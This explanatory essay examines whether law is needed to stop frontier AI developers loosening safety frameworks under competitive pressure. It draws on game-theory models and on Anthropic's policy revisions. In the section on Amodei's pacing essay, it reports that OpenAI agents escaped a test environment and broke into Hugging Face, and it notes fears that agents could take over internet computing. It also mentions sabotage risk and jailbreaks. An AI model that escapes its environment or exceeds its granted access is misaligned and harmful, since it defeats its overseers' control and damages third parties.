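# Whether bright-line legal rules are needed to stop AI developers weakening safety commitments under competition

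## What the dispute is about

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023 many of them have published their own rules for handling models that could do serious harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon. Most of these rules began as voluntary commitments, which are safety promises that no law requires and that the company can change. Some companies have since loosened theirs and cited competitors as a reason. The dispute is over whether the law should prevent that, and with what kind of rule.

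Supporters of legal rules argue that a company that writes its own safety rules, judges whether it has kept them and can rewrite them will loosen them when rivals gain ground. Keeping the rules slows the company down and reduces its revenue and market position now, while the disaster they guard against may never happen and would mostly harm other people if it did. Even a careful company may loosen its rules, because if it holds a model back while others release theirs, it loses money and influence and the public still faces much the same danger. Each company can see that its rivals are under the same pressure, so each has reason to doubt that their restraint will last. A law would bind all of them at the same time, and none of them could change it. On this view, the law must set at least some of the limits.

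Brittney Gallagher makes nearly this argument in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, drawing on the records of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher expressly blames the arrangement rather than the negligence of the people in it. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the central promise to pause from its policy. Gallagher thinks the policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone". According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has himself asked American lawmakers for binding rules and has argued that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

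### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Developers need one because a new model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked, which they discover by testing. In 2023, Anthropic compared this to each new model of car having some chance of gaining a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost.

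METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. All twelve companies list safeguards against misuse of a released model, and eleven list measures to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

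All twelve policies also provide for revision. This is sensible in so young a field, since companies may need to correct bad thresholds, but it also lets them drop expensive ones.

OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

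### If-then commitments

Most frameworks work mainly through if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and if Y is not ready, the developer must delay deployment or development. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, argued that it appeals partly because people who disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive can accept the same commitment. Those who expect such models soon expect the safeguards soon, and the others foresee little burden beyond the testing.

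Karnofsky works through one case at length, the fear that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He first defines what he calls a tripwire, which is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he roughly describes this person as having a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. He adds that a substantial chance might mean anything above 10 per cent.

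The developer then has to find out whether its model can do this. An ideal experiment would give one group of novices the model and another only search engines and textbooks, then compare how many in each group ended up with a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use stand-ins. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks that are about as hard but involve a harmless substitute. More often, they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering questions is easier than coaching a real attacker, so a model that does badly is unlikely to make a good adviser. A good score doesn't prove that the model would make a good one, but it means these questions can no longer rule the danger out, and the developer has to run more demanding tests or assume that the tripwire is near. Karnofsky notes that a company can build in a margin by requiring the safeguards when results suggest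 the capability is close.

If they do, the company may release only a version of the model from which a determined attacker would reliably fail to extract the advice. It must also store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A separate team, perhaps from outside the company, checks the first safeguard by trying to trick the model into helping, and certifies the safeguard only if these attempts fail. If the team succeeds, the company must delay the release. If the company cannot protect the weights, it should not store such a model at all, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

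Someone has to decide how hard the testers should try to draw out the model's abilities, which score counts as close, and when a safeguard is good enough. Under a purely voluntary framework, the company decides, often with a product ready to sell. Karnofsky wrote that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that regulators would eventually have to be stricter with developers than developers would be with themselves.

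He also described an "escape clause", which lets a company drop its commitments if a developer that ignores such commitments is close to building more capable models. This is a competitor clause, meaning it makes a safeguard depend on what rival developers do. It protects a careful company from falling behind a reckless one, but it also allows one reckless company to release all the careful ones from their promises.

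### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

The Biden administration secured the first set of promises, announcing on 21 July 2023 that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight commitments. The text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Among other things, the companies agreed to protect unreleased model weights, to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, and to test those systems before release, partly with independent experts. None of the commitments named a level of danger at which a company would hold a model back.

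Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic 2023) took effect on 19 September 2023 and was the first framework of its kind from a major AI developer. It sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, and required stricter security and testing at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the safeguards for their level.

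In a footnote to that policy, Anthropic said it might move a model down a level if, for example, defences against biological attack improved, but not on the grounds that other companies' language models had become just as dangerous. It said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each company lowers its safeguards because others have done so or may do so. On this point, at least, the first framework did the opposite of a competitor clause.

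OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework by the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. By then governments were trying to get other developers to do the same. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). METR counts four more that joined later.

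The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), went well beyond the White House list. Each signatory committed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. In the extreme case, if it could not keep risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". But the companies were to set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and their approaches "may evolve in the future" so long as they explained the changes publicly. The signatories also defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the category changes as the technology advances. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the agreement that day but said other regulatory measures would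 "obviously" have to accompany it.

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published new safety frameworks around the time of the French summit in February 2025. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford took this as a sign that the industry was treating its promises seriously, but warned that companies could withdraw them at any time with little immediate consequence.

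### Bright-line rules and standards

A legislature that wanted to turn some of these promises into law would have to decide whether to word each one as a bright-line rule or as a standard. Traffic law uses both. A speed limit is a bright-line rule, which means a court can establish a breach from stated facts with little judgement. A roadside camera can usually supply those facts. A duty to drive carefully is a standard, a legal duty stated in general terms, and courts decide case by case what it requires. Driving at forty kilometres an hour may be careful on a dry, empty road but careless in fog outside a school. Drivers know the speed limit before they set out, but in a hard case they learn only afterwards what driving carefully required.

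For AI, a ban on releasing any model that scores above a fixed threshold on a specified test would be a bright-line rule. The score would be the rule's trigger, the measured fact that brings it into force. A duty to take reasonable care before release would be a standard.

Companies have already faced this choice in their own frameworks. xAI wrote numerical thresholds, including one, cited by Gallagher, that bars it from deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Microsoft preferred qualitative thresholds because, it said, they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing. Whether a rule is precise is therefore a separate question from whether it is legally binding. Karnofsky's tripwire could be either a standard ("a substantial chance") or a line ("more than 10 per cent"), although nobody can run the only experiment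 that would measure the percentage directly.

### Three separate questions

People in this dispute often conflate three questions: whether competition weakens safety commitments, whether law is the remedy, and whether the law should consist of bright-line rules. Someone can answer yes to any one of these without having to answer yes to the next.

Few people deny outright that competition weakens commitments. Gallagher and Wildeford both say it does, and Wildeford compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by cutting corners although all would be better off if none did. Amodei (2026) comes closest to disagreeing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls the race to the bottom "very real" but thinks a race to the top can counteract it. In a race to the top, one company's better safety practice leads others to adopt it, for example because job candidates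 ask for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the "top" Anthropic is racing towards is inadequate.

Opinion on whether law is the remedy divides along less familiar lines, since some of the companies are asking for regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings meeting political resistance in Washington. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and Republicans in Congress have largely followed him, while Democratic leaders, whose party takes control of both chambers in January 2027, want a bill. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, objects more to regulation than to the concerns behind it. In remarks reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through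 Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called a proposed federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences, and predicted that the delays would give China the lead. Wildeford takes a middle position. He expects that binding rules will probably be necessary, but he points out that airlines worked out many safety practices voluntarily before regulators wrote them into law, and he warns against legislating before anyone knows which practices work.

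Even people who want a law disagree about fixed lines. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is, in Casar's words, "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban is the firmest kind of law, but Casar's phrase isn't measurable, so a working ban would still need a defined trigger. Amodei would fix at least one interval, a wait of about 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Regulators could extend that wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

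Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, opposes detailed bright-line rules. He sees it as a strength that California's frontier AI law makes companies publish and follow frameworks without prescribing their content, because he thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Karnofsky has doubts about voluntary promises, but in 2024 he thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular if-then commitments. Gallagher concedes that Ball is probably right that policymakers should not write the technical standards. He would give the work to independent expert bodies under government supervision, much as a private board overseen by a federal regulator writes American accounting rules.

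## Why competition can weaken safety commitments

A numerical example makes Wildeford's comparison with a prisoner's dilemma easier to follow. Suppose two companies, A and B, have each promised to keep some costly safeguards, and each must now decide whether to keep or relax them without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented and represent everything the managers care about, including profit, reputation and the risk of disaster. Higher numbers are better.

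| | B keeps its safeguards | B relaxes them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A relaxes them | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to keep or relax their safeguards. If B keeps its safeguards, A gets 3 points by keeping its own and 5 by relaxing them. If B relaxes, A gets 0 by keeping and 1 by relaxing. Whatever B does, A does better by relaxing. The same is true for B, so both relax and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping their safeguards. Promises don't change this, because even if A were certain that B would keep its word, A would gain 2 by breaking its own.

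A penalty can reverse this if the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is above 2, the most a company can gain by relaxing its safeguards. For example, a fine of 10 with a one-in-four chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 2.5. Relaxing alone then brings A 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 it gets by keeping its safeguards. Relaxing alongside B brings A minus 1.5, which is less than the 0 it gets by keeping them. An expected penalty of 1.5 would stop the companies from both relaxing, but if one kept its safeguards, the other would still do better by relaxing.

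The incentives change if a company that relaxes alone gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because its customers leave or being first is worth less than it seemed. A now prefers to keep its safeguards if B keeps its own (3 against 2), but still prefers to relax if B relaxes (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and are each tempted to go after a hare. There are two stable outcomes, one where both companies keep their safeguards and one where both relax them, since in either case neither gains by switching alone. With these payoffs, A should keep its safeguards if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. A promise from B that A can verify may therefore be enough to make A keep its safeguards, without any penalty.

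The need for law depends partly on whether a developer would gain by relaxing its safeguards while its competitors kept theirs. If it would, only a change in the payoffs will keep the safeguards in place, and a legal penalty is one way to change them. If it would not, developers mainly need a reliable way to check on each other, which an outside inspector might provide. Nobody can directly measure how much a developer would gain by relaxing its safeguards alone.

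The rule can leave A and B worse off if it does not bind a third company, C. Suppose C relaxes its safeguards. Any company that keeps its safeguards while a rival relaxes still gets 0. If two companies relax and the third does not, those two get 2 each, and if all three relax, they get 1 each. An expected penalty above 2 still deters A and B, but they now get 0 each, whereas without the rule they would get 1. With only two companies, the rule raised their payoffs from 1 to 3, so both had reason to ask for it. Now both have reason to lobby against it, and the public is still exposed to C's models. A verified promise between A and B fails too, because each does better by relaxing once C has. This assumes that C is close enough to A and B to take their business, and much of the argument about Chinese developers is over whether they are that close.

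### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety as a sliding scale rather than a choice between keeping and relaxing commitments. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Taking fewer precautions therefore improves a team's chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it wins.

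Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability, µ, is high, teams' capabilities vary widely, so capability matters more relative to risk-taking and a team gains little by cutting precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

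"Racing to the Precipice" first considers *n* teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Capability ranges from 0 to µ, *s* is a team's safety level, and *e* is the enmity between teams. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* times *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut only adds danger. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. With µ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. If *e* falls to 0.5, those chances fall to zero and 60 per cent.

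Their least expected result was that giving teams information about capability can raise the chance of disaster. With two teams and µ and enmity still at 1, the chance rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own capability, and it stays at 67 if each learns the other's as well. At an enmity of 0.5, it rises from zero to 56 per cent when teams know only their own capability, and to 42 per cent when they know both teams'. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risks with safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, so it can take few precautions when a rival is close.

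In this model, more teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and they are less likely to win against a large field. A more recent paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that agrees with the usual result. In that model, splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

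In the 2013 model, teams compete in a single race, each team makes one decision, and only the winner's precautions matter. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that most models of AI development focus on such winner-takes-all races, although shared testing or other cooperation could produce different behaviour. Real developers release one AI system after another and can react to their rivals.

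*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can react to each other by choosing at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what that knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when this risk is low, and pacing, in which the leader stops to let safety catch up, is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, much as in the stag hunt.

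Their result on information is the opposite of the 2013 one. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy is therefore safer in a one-off contest but more dangerous in a continuing one, which frontier development more closely resembles. That favours requiring developers to disclose their internal capabilities. The model also gives another reason to doubt that companies will restrain themselves, because its firms count a disaster only as lost profit. A risk may be large enough for the public to want a slowdown but too small for the firms to choose one.

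*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is even more pessimistic. In its model, the players race however large the catastrophe would be, because the winner gains so much that the fear of coming second removes the value of waiting. If that is right, making companies more afraid of a catastrophe will not slow them down. The disagreement seems to depend largely on how big and lasting the first company's advantage would be, and on whether the others could respond in time.

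### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked what might lead companies to keep their safeguards without being forced to. They identified five factors, four of which correspond to the numbers in the table above. Cooperation becomes more likely if companies gain more from mutual restraint (the 3), lose less when a rival does not reciprocate (the 0), gain less by exploiting a rival's restraint (the 5), or do worse when everyone cuts corners (the 1). The fifth factor is trust, meaning how likely each company thinks the others are to cooperate.

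Trust alone can be enough for companies to cooperate in the second game, but not in the first. Askell and her co-authors add that repeated dealings make the first game more like the second, because a company that cheats may lose its rivals' cooperation later. They also warn that when an agreement is vague, a company may not be able to tell whether a rival has broken it, and so may not know when to respond. The precision of a bright-line rule can therefore help even when no court is involved.

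They also consider why drug companies, which profit from getting to market early, do not all race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. AI companies bear less of it because buyers can't easily judge whether a complex model is safe, many of the victims would be people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

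That is a case for some kind of regulation, but Askell and colleagues do not think it would be easy to design. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies might move to another country. Their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first. They acknowledge that later entrants do better in some markets, which leaves less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

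### When regulating a race does harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) found in *To regulate or not* that penalties can also make things worse. In their evolutionary model, developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning the most. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and advance at speed 1, while unsafe developers skip the precautions and advance at a higher speed, *s*, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the final prize is large and close, the outcome depends mainly on the risk of a setback and how much faster unsafe developers advance.

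Suppose unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones. If their chance of a setback is above 78 per cent, the risk is enough to deter unsafe development and regulation changes nothing. Below 33 per cent, unsafe development gives the group a higher average payoff, so penalising it makes the group worse off. Between these figures, everyone would do better if all were safe, but developers all become unsafe by copying the most successful. Regulation helps only in this range. The boundaries are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones, so both rise as the speed advantage grows.

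The averages cover only the developers in the race. If the model also counted harm to bystanders, unsafe development would stop being worthwhile at a lower level of risk, which matters a great deal when the feared harm is an epidemic. A legislature faces a harder problem, because it must know roughly which range it is in before it acts. With a new technology, it may not find out until the technology is in wide use and changing course is difficult.

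Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) proposed voluntary agreements between developers in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers can agree to be safe, and a penalty slows the development of any that sign and then cheat. A developer that declines to sign can take risks without punishment. In simulations, most developers declined to sign when the danger was low, and innovated freely. When the danger was in the lower part of the middle range, the dominant strategy was to sign, keep the agreement and punish cheats, but to be unsafe with anyone who refused to sign. The agreements worked whether the other developer or an outside institution imposed the penalty. Where punishing a cheat slowed the punisher too much, some developers signed and cheated.

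This is the best formal support for voluntary commitments, but the commitments in it carry penalties, which most safety frameworks lacked at first. The winning strategy also resembles a competitor clause and has the same weakness, although the threat to drop safeguards may persuade some rivals to negotiate.

### The race to the top

Competition may also improve safety, and Amodei's November 2026 essay describes how Anthropic tries to bring this about. He writes that many recruits chose the company because of a particular responsible practice. When they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic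 publishes.

He likens all this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because much of it happens without anyone's direction. He also admits that a company has the most influence over its rivals when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

In terms of the two-company game, Amodei is describing a way to cut the payoff for relaxing alone from 5 to 2, which removes the incentive to do it. A company that drops a safety practice loses recruits and customers to one that keeps it. His evidence comes largely from private conversations that outsiders can't check. The spread of safety frameworks provides more public evidence, which is mixed. OpenAI followed Anthropic within months, but Meta took about seventeen months, and by then governments were asking for frameworks too. Imitation may have helped, but it was slow and was not the only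 pressure.

The main objection is that companies will compete only on the kinds of safety that buyers or staff can see. A customer whose AI system deletes the wrong files will notice and may go elsewhere, but cannot tell if the developer skipped half its tests of whether the system would help someone make biological weapons. Even a customer who did know might not pay for better testing, since the victims of an attack would mostly be other people.

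*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) supports part of this objection with a formal model in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider, however, may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of the safety it creates. Frontier developers are often in the provider's position, so competition among the firms that buy from them may do little to make the underlying model safer.

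Employees see more of a company's practices than customers do, and losing them can be expensive, so competition for staff may improve some practices that customers would never notice. But job candidates are outsiders too, and must rely largely on what companies publish and what current staff will tell them. A company also has little reason to adopt a particular safety practice if it can hire enough people who don't care about it. Amodei does not treat the race to the top as a replacement for law.

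### What developers say about their own position

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the speed of AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. A day later, Fortune (2026) put the number above 1,200. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

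Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an open letter from employees of frontier AI labs. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They write that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they do not ask for the slowdown itself or for any particular law.

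OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, suggesting that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its DeepMind division. These shares are small, but the signatories include many senior people. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent. Its absence matters because even a sincere agreement among the other companies could fail if xAI stayed out and gained ground.

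Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* treats the letter as evidence of a prisoner's dilemma, but the letter fits a stag hunt about as well. Its signatories say that no company wants to slow down alone, which is true in both games. The difference is that in a stag hunt a company would gladly slow down if its rivals did, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would still press ahead.

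In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that it was time to slow AI development. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. And in July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

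His plan has three steps, only the first of which a company can take alone. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would seek similar limits with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

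Amodei says that some forms of the second step are "legally challenging" and would need government support. One obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. An OpenAI employee who signed the July letter raised the same problem. So companies may need help from government even in a stag hunt, where they would keep an agreement if the law allowed them to make one. In that case, a legal exemption and a trusted inspector might help more than a fine.

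Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, appears to hold a similar view of the race. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Semafor reported that he and Amodei had recently suggested that no single AI company could slow development without some involvement from regulators. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk voiced support for pacing after the September essay.

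These people are worth listening to because they make the decisions, or work beside those who do, and see pressures that outsiders can only guess at. Some of what they say is also awkward for them. A chief executive who says competition makes it hard to be careful is admitting that his company may not keep its promises. People at rival companies have plenty of reasons to disagree, yet they describe the problem similarly.

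But they have much to gain from this account. It makes a company's choice to weaken its safeguards look forced on it by rivals, and an Anthropic executive used much the same reasoning to defend dropping the pause. A slowdown could also protect the companies already in front. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the regulation Amodei wants would probably entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors. The July letter was also not wholly independent of management, since Altman said, according to Axios, that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language.

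Such statements can also help bring about what they describe. If a company announces that it cannot slow down alone, its rivals have less reason to expect restraint from it, and in a stag hunt that may be enough to make them relax their own safety commitments.

Some people outside the AI companies have reached a similar conclusion. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to coordinate because they thought joint efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their agreement makes it harder to dismiss the diagnosis as a sales pitch, although much of what they know about the most advanced models comes from the developers.

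There is also some evidence that a company can slow down alone. Altman has said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But OpenAI stopped after a serious failure that had already harmed another company. Following a safety framework is harder, because a developer may have to stop when the only sign of danger is a test result that its rivals have never seen.

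## What companies have done with their commitments

Anthropic has kept the old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, so outsiders can see how its promises changed. It revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Most of the revisions were small, but the ones in October 2024 and February 2026 made its promises depend much more on what competitors do.

### How Anthropic loosened its first promises

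In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself one exception to its promise to pause, which Williams and Freund quote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it, so the exception would not have covered competition from a rival that was merely careless.

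The second version, of October 2024, made the exception much easier to use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, gives the full wording. The company might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

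If a rival already sells a model that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, a terrorist who can use that model gains little from a second one. Anthropic's safeguards would then protect few people, and Anthropic would still lose customers because of them. But every company can make this argument about its rivals. Even if each is right that its own model adds little risk, the public may still end up with several unguarded models, one of which is easier to obtain or better at the task.

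Anthropic's conditions for using the clause were that it acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and work hard to persuade the US government to act. That would have made the clause embarrassing to use. But few readers would have noticed it, because Anthropic put it in a footnote and left it out of the changelog's account of the most notable changes. In 2023 the company had refused to move a model to a lower safety level on similar grounds.

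Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy kept the promise to pause alongside the clause. If a model needed the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, and Anthropic could not provide them at once, its chief executive and a designated officer could approve quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If those measures also fell short, Anthropic would withdraw a released model, or delete the weights of one it could not protect. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until it had the required security.

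This was already softer than the 2023 policy in one respect. The 2023 policy promised that Anthropic would stop supplying new customers if it discovered that a released model could pass the tests for dangerous capabilities after all. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a reader's comparison of the two versions, quotes that promise and calls its replacement "slightly worse".

Anthropic gave technical reasons for most of its other changes.

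| Date | What Anthropic changed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It would run full tests after six months of accumulated improvements, instead of three | The shorter interval left teams too little time to improve the tests |
| October 2024 | It dropped a fixed safety margin between a tested model and the danger threshold | The science of testing could not yet support a precise figure |
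| March 2025 | It dropped a promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | Dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels |
| May 2025 | It excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what ASL-3 security must prevent | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers lay elsewhere |
| February 2026 | It dropped the promise to pause | A pause by one company could leave the world less safe if others carried on |

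These reasons are plausible, but they came from the company whose duties were being reduced, and twice Anthropic relaxed a rule it had just failed to meet. In a review published with version 2, Anthropic admitted four shortfalls against the 2023 policy and judged the risk minimal in each case. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and version 2 doubled the interval between rounds. Its tests in one field were not designed to establish the required safety margin, which version 2 dropped. Anthropic had also used weak methods for drawing out a model's abilities in some tests, and had replaced some of the tests named in the policy without amending the policy, which on one reading it should have done.

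This looks more like learning than a race to the bottom. The three-day delay endangered nobody, and a margin that nobody can measure is a poor basis for a rule. Still, a regulated company that failed to meet a rule would have had to persuade someone else to change it.

The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic narrowed the security standard just as the commitment took effect, in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards in place. It argued that the standard mainly guarded against large numbers of people misusing a model, and that a few disloyal employees made little difference to that risk. The argument may well be correct, but a company short of time would have had reason to make it even if it were wrong.

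The policy did make Anthropic do some things that it might otherwise have neglected. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 and led the later rewrite, gives it much of the credit for Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The defences needed work from many teams with different priorities and sometimes different views of what was dangerous. Karnofsky doubts that they would have managed it without something like the policy to hold them to a shared goal. He is less sure that the result was worth all the effort, which makes his account more credible.

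### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached AI R&D-4, the company's threshold for a model that can do the whole job of one of its junior researchers. But it conceded that this level of ability was getting harder to rule out and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to set out a full case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The company chose to publish a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy that set these rules with one that had neither the threshold nor the requirement to make that case.

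Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which restraint by one party achieves little unless the others join in. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. By its own account, the company dropped the promise because of competition it expected, before any rival had forced the choice.

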